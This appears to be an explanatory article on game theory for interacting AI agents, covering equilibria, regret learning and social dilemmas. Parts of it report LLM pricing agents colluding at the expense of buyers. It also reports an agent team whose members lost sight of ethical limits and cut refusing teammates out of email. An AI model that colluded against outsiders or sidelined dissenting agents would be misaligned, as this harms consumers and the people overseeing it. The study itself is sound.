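# Equilibria and collusion among interacting AI agents that pursue separate goals

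## What makes the interaction of AI agents a game

An AI agent is a software system that chooses actions toward a goal, usually on behalf of a person or organisation that economists call its principal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe agents that search, negotiate and buy in digital markets for their principals. When agents with different principals interact, what each one achieves depends partly on what the others do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations, which it calls games, and its examples range from price wars to two cars meeting at a junction. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no party has reason to change its own choice if the others keep theirs. Some equilibria are good for everyone, some leave all the agents worse off than they could have been, and in some the agents do well by cooperating at the expense of outsiders,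 which is collusion.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market of this sort that the company ran in San Francisco in December 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each and a Claude agent to trade their belongings for them. The agents posted listings and haggled in a chat channel without consulting the employees. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and ping-pong balls. A seller generally gained from a higher price and a buyer from a lower one, but both usually preferred some deal to none.

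### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game has players, and each player has a set of actions. A strategy is a complete plan for choosing among them. In a one-round game, it is either an action or a set of probabilities for picking each action at random (a mixed strategy). In a longer game, it is a rule, such as "charge High until the other seller charges Low". A payoff is a number, often profit, that measures how well a player does in a given outcome.

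A best response is a strategy that gives a player its highest expected payoff, given what the others do. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) defines player i's strategy σᵢ as a best response if uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for every alternative σ′ᵢ open to that player, where uᵢ is the player's expected payoff and σ₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise over their actions. Some games have several, and there are also looser equilibrium concepts.

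The definition covers only whether an outcome is stable, not how good it is for the players. The usual standard for judging that is the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which no player can do better without another doing worse. An outcome below the frontier is wasteful because some change would help at least one player and hurt none.

### Two sellers and two prices

Suppose two agents sell the same product for different owners. Each sets its price once, High or Low, without seeing the other's choice, and they cannot make a binding deal.

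| | Seller B charges High | Seller B charges Low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A charges High | A earns 10, B earns 10; buyers gain 10 | A earns 0, B earns 15; buyers gain 24 |
| Seller A charges Low | A earns 15, B earns 0; buyers gain 24 | A earns 5, B earns 5; buyers gain 30 |

If seller B charges High, seller A earns 10 by charging High and 15 by charging Low. If B charges Low, A earns nothing by charging High and 5 by charging Low. Low earns A 5 more in both cases, so it is A's best response whatever B charges. The table is symmetric, so the same is true for B. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore Low–Low, where each seller earns 5. A seller that switches to High alone drops from 5 to 0.

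Low–Low lies below the sellers' Pareto frontier because both sellers would earn more, 10 each, at High–High. The two lopsided outcomes are on the frontier because any move away from them would reduce the earnings of the seller that makes 15. If the sellers took turns undercutting each other, each would earn 7.5 on average, which is more than at the equilibrium but less than at High–High. The game is a prisoner's dilemma. The buyers are not players because they make no choices in the game, but their gains will matter for deciding what counts as collusion.

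### Two kinds of agent

The definition of equilibrium does not specify how a player arrives at its strategy. The studies of AI sellers use two kinds of agents, which arrive at their strategies in very different ways.

One kind of agent is the trial-and-error learner, which most often uses a method called Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with one number for every pairing of a situation (say, last round's two prices) with an action. Each number is its current estimate of the total profit that will follow from taking that action in that situation. After every round, it updates the number for the action it just took by the rule new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + γ × best value in the next situation). The learning rate α sets how quickly new results replace old estimates, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rounds count. The learner usually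 takes the action with the highest number for its current situation, but occasionally tries one at random.

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), for instance, uses a learning rate of 0.15, and in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) the random trials grow steadily rarer as training goes on. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) credits Watkins and Dayan (1992) with the result that a single Q-learner with exhaustive exploration reaches an optimal policy in a Markov decision process, where the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current situation and the learner's own action. A rival that is also learning breaks this condition. The Low price that earned 15 last month may earn 5 this month because the rival has changed its habits.

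The other kind is the language model agent, a model trained on text that receives its goal in words and responds with an action. The standard example is *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), in which GPT-4, a now outdated model, sets prices for competing firms. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the procedure. A run lasts 300 rounds, and in each round every agent gets a fresh prompt with its goal, its costs, a price ceiling, the market history of the previous 100 rounds, and the "plans and insights" it wrote in the previous round. The model then reasons in writing, revises its plans and sets a price. It has no memory between rounds except the prompt, so its notes serve the same purpose as a Q-learner's table of numbers.

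A language model also starts with a good deal of knowledge. For example, it already knows that a lower price tends to sell more, while a new Q-learner has to learn this by losing sales. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* compared two wordings of the goal, only one of which mentioned this effect. Agents given the other wording still consistently answered correctly when asked about it.

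### Shared, mixed and opposed interests

How much trouble a game can cause depends on how the players' goals relate. In a common-interest game, all players rank the outcomes identically, as two agents do when they win or lose as a team. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same total, so with two players one side's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. Games between these extremes are mixed-motive games. The two sellers are in a mixed-motive game because their joint profit is 20, 15 or 10 depending on their prices, so they can gain together, but each does best when it alone undercuts. Players in identical positions can still be rivals, as when two agents want the same prize.

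*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by where the agents' interests fall on this scale and by whether we want the agents to cooperate.

Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" to mean a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which cars pull to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. More communication between the agents should prevent many of these failures, and Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to become less common as AI systems improve.

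A later experiment partly supports them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of up to 80 Claude agents that had to build a computer game together. In an early version, 18 of 30 agents opened a code branch with the same name. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but largely by avoiding each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared code and got it merged. All the finished games were bad.

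In mixed-motive settings, where agents' goals differ but cooperation is still wanted, Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome below the Pareto frontier, from warfare to an overfished lake. This is broader than ordinary usage. It helps to reserve "conflict" for costly action by which agents block, harm or threaten one another, and to call a game a social dilemma when each player's own incentives lead to a result below the frontier, whether or not anyone attacks. Two sellers stuck at Low–Low are in a social dilemma but not in conflict in this narrower sense.

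Collusion is cooperation that we do not want. It typically arises in markets, but Hammond and colleagues say it can also occur among agents with matching goals if those goals are bad. They list no case in which agents with wholly opposed goals should cooperate, because each could gain only by another's loss.

A welcome result and collusion can have the same payoffs. Suppose two fishing fleets, each choosing between a small catch and a large one, faced the same profits as the two sellers. Most people would be glad to see the fleets earn 10 each, because that would spare the fish. When the sellers earn 10 each, their customers pay higher prices.

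### Why aligning each agent is not enough

Most research on AI safety deals with one system at a time, and much of it is about alignment, which in the narrow sense means that an agent acts according to its principal's values and preferences. Suppose both sellers hand their pricing to agents that are perfectly aligned and never miscalculate. Each agent charges Low, since Low earns its principal 5 more whatever the other agent does. Both principals end up with 5, though they would have preferred 10. Making either agent more aligned or more capable would not change this outcome.

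Sourbut and colleagues distinguish control problems, which arise between an agent and its principal, from cooperation problems, which arise between agents. Either can come from goals or from ability, and Anthropic's markets show control problems of both origins. In *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees after a five-minute chat about their tastes. An agent's ranking of the books agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, where chance would give 50%, so the agents knew only part of what their principals preferred. In Project Deal, the gap was in skill. A seller represented by the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got $2.68 more on average for the same item than one represented by the smaller Haiku 4.5, in a market where the median price was $12.

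Perfect control would close both gaps but would not solve the cooperation problem. In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they had taken different roads, they would have averaged 4.

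Sourbut and colleagues measure the loss at equilibrium as a fraction. The numerator is the best average payoff the game allows minus the average payoff at equilibrium. The denominator is the average payoff if every player got its best payoff minus the average if every player got its worst. For the two sellers, the loss is (10 − 5) / (15 − 0), or a third. Sourbut and colleagues also prove that the fraction can be arbitrarily close to 1 at a game's only equilibrium, even with two players, two actions each, perfect alignment and perfect individual competence. For example, if the Low–Low profit falls from 5 to 0.1 and the reward for undercutting falls from 15 to 10.1, Low is still the best response to either price, and the loss is 9.9 / 10.1, or 98%.

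Agents with nearly identical goals can still end up with an outcome that is bad for all of them, as a further result in the same paper shows. The traveller's dilemma illustrates why. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the higher one gives 2 to the other. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they agree almost entirely about which outcomes are good. Yet whenever one player names a number above 2, the other does best by naming one less. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to name 2 and receive 2, although they would each have received 100 if both had named 100.

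All this depends on a narrow idea of alignment. Hammond and colleagues note that some writers use the word in a broader sense, in which a properly aligned agent would care about everybody. Alignment in that sense would change the game by giving the two selling agents a common interest. If both aimed at the total gain of sellers and buyers, the outcomes would be worth 30, 39 or 40, and the agents would settle on Low–Low, the best outcome for society as a whole. But an owner who wants profit has little reason to employ such an agent, and agents with a common interest can still miscoordinate.

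These results are about idealised players. Anthropic draws a similar lesson from its experiments, that coordination follows from neither "stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level", but experiments are harder to interpret than proofs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reviews several recent studies of groups of agents and points out that none established that the members were perfectly aligned to begin with. A bad result for the group may therefore just reflect faults its members already had.

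One of those studies, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), at least allows a comparison, because it gave the same model the same tasks alone and in a team. The agents in a team shared a goal, so this is not a mixed-motive game. Teams built on Claude Opus 4.1 did better on business goals and worse on the developer's written standards of conduct. On the consultancy tasks, the single agent scored 2.27 points higher on conduct on a seven-point scale, even after the researchers excluded every case in which the model had refused the job. Agents working on a narrow part of a problem lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole. When some members of a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on.

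## Equilibrium concepts and whether AI agents reach them

Low is the better price for each of the two sellers whatever the other does, so neither has to predict the other's price. In most games, though, the best choice depends on what the others will do. Suppose two self-driving cars from different companies reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can yield or go. Car A's payoff comes first in each cell.

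| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game chicken. If B yields, A gets 7 by going and 6 by yielding. If B goes, A gets 2 by yielding and 0 by going. So there are two equilibria without randomness, one in which only A goes and one in which only B goes. If both yield, they get 6 each, but this is not an equilibrium because either car could gain 1 by going.

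### Random choices and shared signals

Chicken also has a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which each car randomises independently. Suppose B yields with probability p. A then gets 6p + 2(1 − p) on average by yielding and 7p by going, and these are equal when p = 2/3. If both cars yield with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing its probabilities. Each gets 14/3, or about 4.67, on average, and they crash one time in nine. B's probabilities have to keep A indifferent between yielding and going, so they depend on A's payoffs, not B's own. People and language models both find this rule hard to follow in practice.

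The cars can do better with a shared signal. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator, such as a computer at the bridge, draws a combination of actions from a distribution σ that everyone knows and privately recommends to each player its action in that combination. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best to follow its recommendation when the others follow theirs. Formally, for every player i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative a′ᵢ, the sum over the other players' actions a₋ᵢ of σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] must be at least 0.

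Suppose the mediator puts probability 1/3 on each outcome except the crash. If one car is told "go", the other has been told "yield", so the first car gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. If a car is told "yield", the other is equally likely to go or to yield, so yielding gives it an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going gives it (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both recommendations are therefore worth following, and each car averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

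The mediator can raise this a little by recommending that both yield more often. Let x be the probability that both yield and y the probability of each outcome in which one car goes. A car told to yield has reason to obey only if 6x + 2y ≥ 7x, which means x ≤ 2y. Since x + 2y = 1, x can be at most 1/2. With x = 1/2 and y = 1/4, each car gets 5.25 on average, and a car told to yield expects 14/3 whether it obeys or not. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, confirms by linear programming that no correlated equilibrium of this game has a total payoff above 10.5.

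The gain depends on privacy, because if both cars could see that the draw was "both yield", each would go. Using a public coin toss to choose between the two pure-strategy equilibria prevents crashes, but it pays each car only 4.5 on average, less than the mixed equilibrium.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a looser version of a correlated equilibrium. Each player only has to do at least as well on average by following its recommendations as by committing to one fixed action before seeing them. The two concepts coincide when two players have two actions each, so the difference doesn't appear in chicken, but it does in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three actions with equal probability and recommends it to both players, so that every round is a tie if they follow. A player that instead committed to any one action in advance would win a third of the time and lose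 a third of the time, which is no better on average than always tying. This is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player that is told to play rock knows the other will play rock too, and can win by playing paper.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one.

### Games that unfold over time

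Now suppose A reaches the bridge first, B sees what A does before choosing, and B plans to go whatever A does. A's best response is to yield, and B then gets 7, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if A did go, B would get 0 by carrying out its plan and 2 by yielding, so its threat to go is not credible.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes empty threats by requiring each player's strategy to be a best response from every point the game could reach, including points that play never reaches. In the only such equilibrium here, A goes, and B's strategy is to yield if A goes and go if A yields.

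A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each player's choice depends only on the current state, such as the number of fish left in a lake, and not on how play got there. Garrido-Merchán points out that a single agent can do just as well under this restriction, but that it rules out some equilibria among several agents because they can no longer respond to one another's past behaviour. The state can itself include some of that behaviour. For example, a Q-learner whose state is last round's two prices can react to an undercut from last round but not to one from ten rounds ago.

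| Equilibrium | No player can gain by | Knowledge and foresight | Shared signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash | changing its own strategy | Correct expectations about the others' probabilities | None |
| Correlated | disobeying a recommendation it has seen | The signal's distribution, and what its own part implies about the others | Yes |
| Coarse correlated | committing to a fixed action beforehand | The signal's distribution; no inference from its own part | Yes |
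| Subgame-perfect | changing its plan at any point, reached or not | What everyone would do after every possible history | None |
| Markov perfect | changing its plan in any state | The current state and how actions change it | None |

### What learning agents reach

Simple learning algorithms do not meet these demanding assumptions. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), a review of the theory, explains that they can still reach some kinds of equilibrium. The key quantity is regret. An agent's external regret is the average payoff per round it would have earned by always playing the best single action, with the others' moves unchanged, minus the average payoff it actually earned. Suppose that over nine rounds of chicken B yielded six times and went three times. A would have earned 42 by always going, and also 42 by always yielding. If A actually earned 36, its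 external regret is 6/9 per round.

Exponential weights is one algorithm that keeps external regret low. It gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the total payoff the action would have earned so far, then picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. With k actions, payoffs between 0 and h, and a suitable learning rate, its expected regret per round after n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n). For chicken, this bound is about 0.12 after 10,000 rounds. The algorithm has to randomize because an opponent that can predict an agent's choice can make that choice a bad one every time. Hartline shows that any deterministic algorithm can therefore have regret that never shrinks.

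The step from low regret to equilibrium is short:

1. Record what every player did in each round.
2. Imagine a mediator who picks one recorded round at random and recommends to each player the action it took in that round.
3. A player that obeys gets, on average, what it actually earned. A player that commits to a fixed action gets what that action would have earned against the same record.
4. The second amount minus the first, for the best fixed action, is external regret. If nobody has any, nobody gains by committing, and the record is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

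Swap regret is a stricter measure. For each action, it compares the player's result in the rounds when it chose that action with what the best replacement would have earned in those rounds. In chicken, A would ask whether it should have yielded in the rounds when it went, and separately whether it should have gone in the rounds when it yielded. The imaginary mediator would recommend "go" to A in exactly the rounds when A went. So if nobody has any swap regret, nobody gains by disobeying a recommendation it has seen, and the record is a correlated equilibrium. Hartline credits Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra (1997) and Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell (2000) with showing that simple learning rules reach correlated equilibria. Blum and Mansour (2007) later found a way to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret by running one copy of it for each action.

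All of this describes the record of play as a whole, but the players' choices may never settle down. Hartline gives the example of a version of rock-paper-scissors that penalizes ties. If the players take turns switching to their best response, they cycle through the same six pairs of actions forever, and the record approaches a correlated equilibrium with equal weight on each pair.

An agent with low swap regret is also harder for a cunning opponent to exploit. Exponential weights and similar algorithms are vulnerable because they go by cumulative totals and so react slowly to change. In another of Hartline's examples, the opponent plays one action for the first half of the game and a different one for the second half, and earns about 1 per round. The most it could have earned by committing to one strategy, with the learner responding as well as possible, is 0. Switching actions this way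 does not work for long against an agent with low swap regret.

Whether firms have low swap regret or only low external regret can affect prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) considers two firms that sell an identical product, where the cheaper firm gets every customer. In any correlated equilibrium, each firm earns at most the margin from pricing one step above cost, so two firms with low swap regret end up pricing close to cost. Some coarse correlated equilibria have much higher prices, and low external regret does not rule them out.

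### Language models in one-round games

Language models do not run a regret-minimizing algorithm, so whether they play equilibria is an empirical question. A model might fail to work out its equilibrium strategy, fail to carry it out, or choose a different one.

Some models have trouble calculating equilibria. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on two-player zero-sum games. It did perfectly on textbook games. On random payoff tables without names, it came close to an equilibrium in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, even though Nie and colleagues counted the best of four attempts. Adding solved examples to the prompt made it worse, and its success on the smallest games fell to 10%. The model had evidently memorised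 the textbook games. After training on solved games with two and three actions, it succeeded on 61% of games with five, so the method can be learned.

Newer models can calculate the equilibrium of small games but often do not act on it. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) uses a game in which the row player wants to match the column player and the column player wants to mismatch. In one version, all the prizes are $10 or $20 except the row player's prize for Top-Left, which is $20, $40 or $80. In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time whatever that prize is, because its probabilities have to keep the column player indifferent between Left and Right. The column player chooses Left with probability 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, respectively.

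Foster tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models. With the largest prize, all six chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies when they reasoned first. People made the same mistake in a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt, where 96% chose Top. Statistical tests rejected equilibrium play for every model in both roles at the two larger prizes. Foster read a sample of the reasoning and found that the models often computed the right probabilities and then picked one action anyway, including in all 20 sampled replies from Haiku as column player.

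In a second test, with no opponent, Foster asked the models to choose one letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini always chose the more likely letter, even when the other should have come up a third of the time. The models were still not properly random when they could see their past choices. Five of the six roughly balanced the letters in a 50–50 task, but they did so by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, a pattern an opponent could easily predict.

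A random number tool mostly fixed this second problem. The average error had been between 15 and 19 percentage points, and it fell to 3 or less for every model. In the game itself, the tool helped only the models that used it. Haiku and Luna used it in most decisions, and an opponent could no longer reliably profit from their habits. Gemini used it every time with the $20 prize but only 38% of the time with the $80 one. Against Gemini and the three open models, an opponent that knew their habits could still earn roughly 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff. None of the three commercial models is its maker's strongest, so stronger models may well do better. Still, anyone who delegates this kind of game to a language model should give it a source of random numbers and check that the model uses it.

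Models also depart from equilibrium in ways that help them. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play one-shot games against copies of themselves, without communication. Each copy knew it was playing the same model and was told to maximise its own reward. On a scale where 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint result, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, but 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, including the prisoner's dilemma. Both models did well in chicken, while most of the 11 open models scored close to 0.

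A positive score in the prisoner's dilemma means that the agents sometimes cooperated when defecting would have given each of them a higher payoff. Cooperating can make sense if an agent reasons that its copy will make the same choice. But because these agents were copies of one model, the result does not show that agents from different companies would cooperate.

Cooperation can also leave agents worse off than equilibrium would. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies a game in which each player starts with 40 units and can pay into a common fund. If the fund misses its target, everyone loses what they have left with probability p. Reaching the target leaves each player with 20 units in equilibrium, while paying nothing leaves 40(1 − p) on average. Below p = 0.5, paying nothing is better for everyone and is the only equilibrium. The paper reports that four of five models, including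 Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20, did worse than this equilibrium in all 50 games at such risks, and the fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in 80%. At higher risks, Haiku never did worse than the worst equilibrium, but Grok did in 93% of games because it paid too much.

### Language models in repeated games

Agents can learn about each other when a game is repeated, and how the prompt describes the game seems to affect whether they reach equilibrium. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents tended to cooperate rather than move towards Nash equilibrium when their prompts covered several rounds and made clear that the game was not zero-sum.

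*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the main early study of regret, mostly tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now outdated. The agents saw the payoffs from earlier rounds but were not told to minimise regret. In six standard types of two-player game and 100 random games with three or four players, their regret per round generally shrank over time and was often lower than that of standard algorithms. By the argument above, such play moves towards coarse correlated equilibria.

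GPT-4o learned more slowly in a longer test against random losses. Over 500 rounds, its total regret grew roughly as t^0.85, compared with t^0.6 for a standard algorithm. Any exponent below 1 means that regret per round shrinks. Park and colleagues also built an adversary that always gave the large loss to whichever action the agent had made more likely. Against it, they could not show that regret per round shrank for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. One would expect this weakness from Hartline's result about deterministic algorithms, and Foster's tests suggest that models still had it in 2026.

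### Resting points and behaviour

An equilibrium describes where play would settle, but not how agents behave before then or whether they ever reach it. Garrido-Merchán argues that a Nash equilibrium is a good test of whether a set of strategies is consistent but a bad target for a learning algorithm, because no general learning process is sure to reach it.

Even when agents reach an equilibrium, they can take too long for it to matter. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where the cheaper firm gets every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings were near the competitive price. But markets in which both algorithms learned only from their own profits took a median of about 600,000 periods to settle, which is 68 years at one price change an hour. Some pairs of language model agents never settled, because one kept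 restoring a high price and the other kept undercutting it.

Kang (2026) gives a theoretical reply in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. The paper proves that agents eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game if they learn to predict one another from past play and come to respond nearly optimally to those predictions. The agents need a "grain of truth", which roughly means that each agent's initial beliefs give some weight to what the others will really do.

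This condition has been hard to satisfy. John Nachbar proved in 1997 that players cannot in general keep a grain of truth and also respond perfectly after every possible history. Kang avoids the problem by requiring good predictions and responses only along the path that play actually takes. Kang's proof also excludes games that have no equilibrium without randomness, such as rock-paper-scissors and Foster's matching game. In Kang's experiments with Qwen 3.5-27B, the agent meant to satisfy the conditions had an added procedure for guessing its opponent's strategy and planning against it. So the theorem applies to agents that reason in a certain way, and no one has yet shown how many deployed agents do.

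A more modest defence of equilibrium analysis does not require agents to converge. Away from equilibrium, at least one agent could gain by changing strategy. The agent may not notice, but its owner might, and can rewrite the prompt or buy another model. Opponents can also exploit an agent that behaves predictably. Equilibrium analysis shows where these pressures lie, even if it predicts short-run prices poorly.

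### Choosing among equilibria

When a game has several equilibria, even agents that play equilibrium strategies have to settle on the same one. In chicken, each driver prefers the equilibrium in which they go and the other yields. If both go, they crash, even though each has played their part in one of the equilibria.

Knowing that two agents "converged to a Nash equilibrium" tells us little about how well they did, because a game can have several equilibria with very different payoffs. Suppose agents A and B must agree on a data format, and each prefers its own company's. A gets 2 and B gets 1 if they both use A's format, A gets 1 and B gets 2 if they both use B's, and both get nothing if they differ. Garrido-Merchán works through a game with these payoffs. In its mixed equilibrium, the agents fail to match five times in nine and average only 2/3 each, which is worse for both than agreeing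 on either format.

Agents sometimes settle on one equilibrium when another would be better for all of them. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if they both hunt a stag. A hunter who hunts the stag alone gets 1, while one who hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile only if the other hunter is at least two-thirds likely to join in. According to Garrido-Merchán, independent learners that make occasional random mistakes tend to end up hunting hares because that equilibrium is safer.

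People often solve such problems with focal points, which are options that stand out for reasons outside the payoffs. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York without communicating, the most common answer was noon at Grand Central Terminal. Language models have their own focal points. In all 1,440 replies to the version of Foster's game with equal top prizes, Gemma 4 as row player chose whichever action the prompt listed first.

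Such habits help copies of a model in games that reward matching choices but hurt them in games that reward different ones. Sinishaw and colleagues found that several open models scored below −0.5 in the second kind of game, where −1 is the worst possible score. Two copies with the same information tend to make the same choice, and nothing in the game specifies which of them should yield. A shared signal would solve this, as it does for the cars.

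The problem grows when agents meet repeatedly, because they can reward and punish each other's past behaviour, which makes many more outcomes stable. Bichler and colleagues note that in a repeated pricing game, prices near the competitive level and prices near the monopoly level can both be equilibria. Which one a pair of agents reaches depends on how they learn, what they can observe and what their prompts contain.

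## Dilemmas in which every agent ends up worse off

A shared signal helps the two cars at the bridge because each car does best to follow it if the other does, but it cannot help the two sellers. If a mediator told both to charge High, each could raise its profit from 10 to 15 by charging Low while the other charged High, so neither would obey. The sellers are in a social dilemma, where following their own incentives leaves both worse off than if both had charged High.

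### How a dilemma differs from a stag hunt

When two players in identical positions can each cooperate or defect, four payoffs determine what kind of game they are in. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Each player then does better by defecting, whatever the other does, because T > R and P > S. Yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, because R > P.

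| Game | Order of payoffs | T, R, P, S in the earlier example | Source of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (two sellers) | T > R > P > S | 15, 10, 5, 0 | Defecting always pays the defector more |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | 3, 4, 3, 1 | Cooperating is risky if the other might not |
| Chicken (two cars) | T > R > S > P | 7, 6, 0, 2 | Each wants the other to give way |

In the stag hunt, the good outcome is an equilibrium. A hunter who expects the other to go for the stag wants to do the same, so the two only need confidence in each other, which a believable promise can provide. A seller's promise to charge High helps less, because the seller still gains by breaking it. In Chicken, the two equilibria without randomness are on the Pareto frontier, because the car that goes gets the highest payoff in the game.

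Plain miscoordination involves no temptation to defect. The 18 Anthropic agents that gave their code branches the same name gained nothing by it, and any of them could have picked another name without being worse off.

Dilemmas can also involve more players, as in a public goods game. Each of n players has one unit to keep or to put into a common pot, which grows by a factor m and is then split equally. A player that contributes gets back only m/n of its own unit, while the group as a whole gets m. The game is a dilemma when m is between 1 and n. With three players and m = 1.5, everyone ends with 1.5 if all contribute and with 1 if nobody does, but if only one player keeps its unit, that player ends with 2.

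Both players can end up worse off even if only one of them is tempted to defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a trust game in which each player gets 10 if both cooperate. If the other player cooperates, the first player would get only 6 by defecting, but the second would get 20. The first player foresees that the second will defect, so it defects too, and each gets 4.

Tewolde and colleagues ran this game, a prisoner's dilemma, a traveller's dilemma and a three-player public goods game with several language models told to maximise their own points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a small Qwen model defected almost every time when they played once. Only the much older GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in three of the games. Together, the models gained about 7% of what full cooperation would have added to their payoffs. Defecting was the right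 choice under their instructions, so better reasoning alone does not solve the problem. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 also regularly failed to choose the stag in the stag hunt, so a bad result for everyone does not by itself show that the agents were in a dilemma.

### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists use the price of anarchy to measure how much a group loses when each member acts in its own interest. It is the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, so a value of 1 means the group loses nothing.

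The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Many drivers travel between two towns, and each is too small a part of the traffic to affect it. A wide road always takes one hour. A narrow road takes x hours if a fraction x of the drivers use it. Since x is never more than 1, the narrow road is never slower. In equilibrium everyone takes it, and the average journey is one hour.

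A planner who sent a fraction x down the narrow road and the rest down the wide one would get an average travel time of x × x + (1 − x) × 1, or x² − x + 1. This is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

Under the planner's arrangement, half the drivers need 30 minutes and the other half still need an hour. No driver is worse off, but they all gain only if they take turns, so that each averages 45 minutes. This is one reason agents may need an agreement as well as a good plan.

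Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio in any road network where travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. The ratio can be worse when travel times rise more steeply. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, everyone still uses it, but the best average falls to about 0.28 hours, so the price of anarchy rises to about 3.5. The price of anarchy grows without limit as the exponent increases.

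When a game has payoffs instead of costs, the price of anarchy is the best total payoff divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. For the two sellers, this is 20/10 = 2, so they make half the profit they could have made. If the buyers' gains also count, Low–Low has a total of 40, the highest in the table, and the price of anarchy is 1. The figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose payoffs it includes.

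### When the dilemma draws on a shared resource

In many dilemmas, agents use up a shared resource over several rounds. This gives them a chance to punish one another, and each choice changes how much is left for the next round.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of language models in this setting. In its fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone caught, and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses permanently. The agents can each take 10 tons every month and end the year with 120 tons, but they get only 20 tons each if they empty the lake in the first month.

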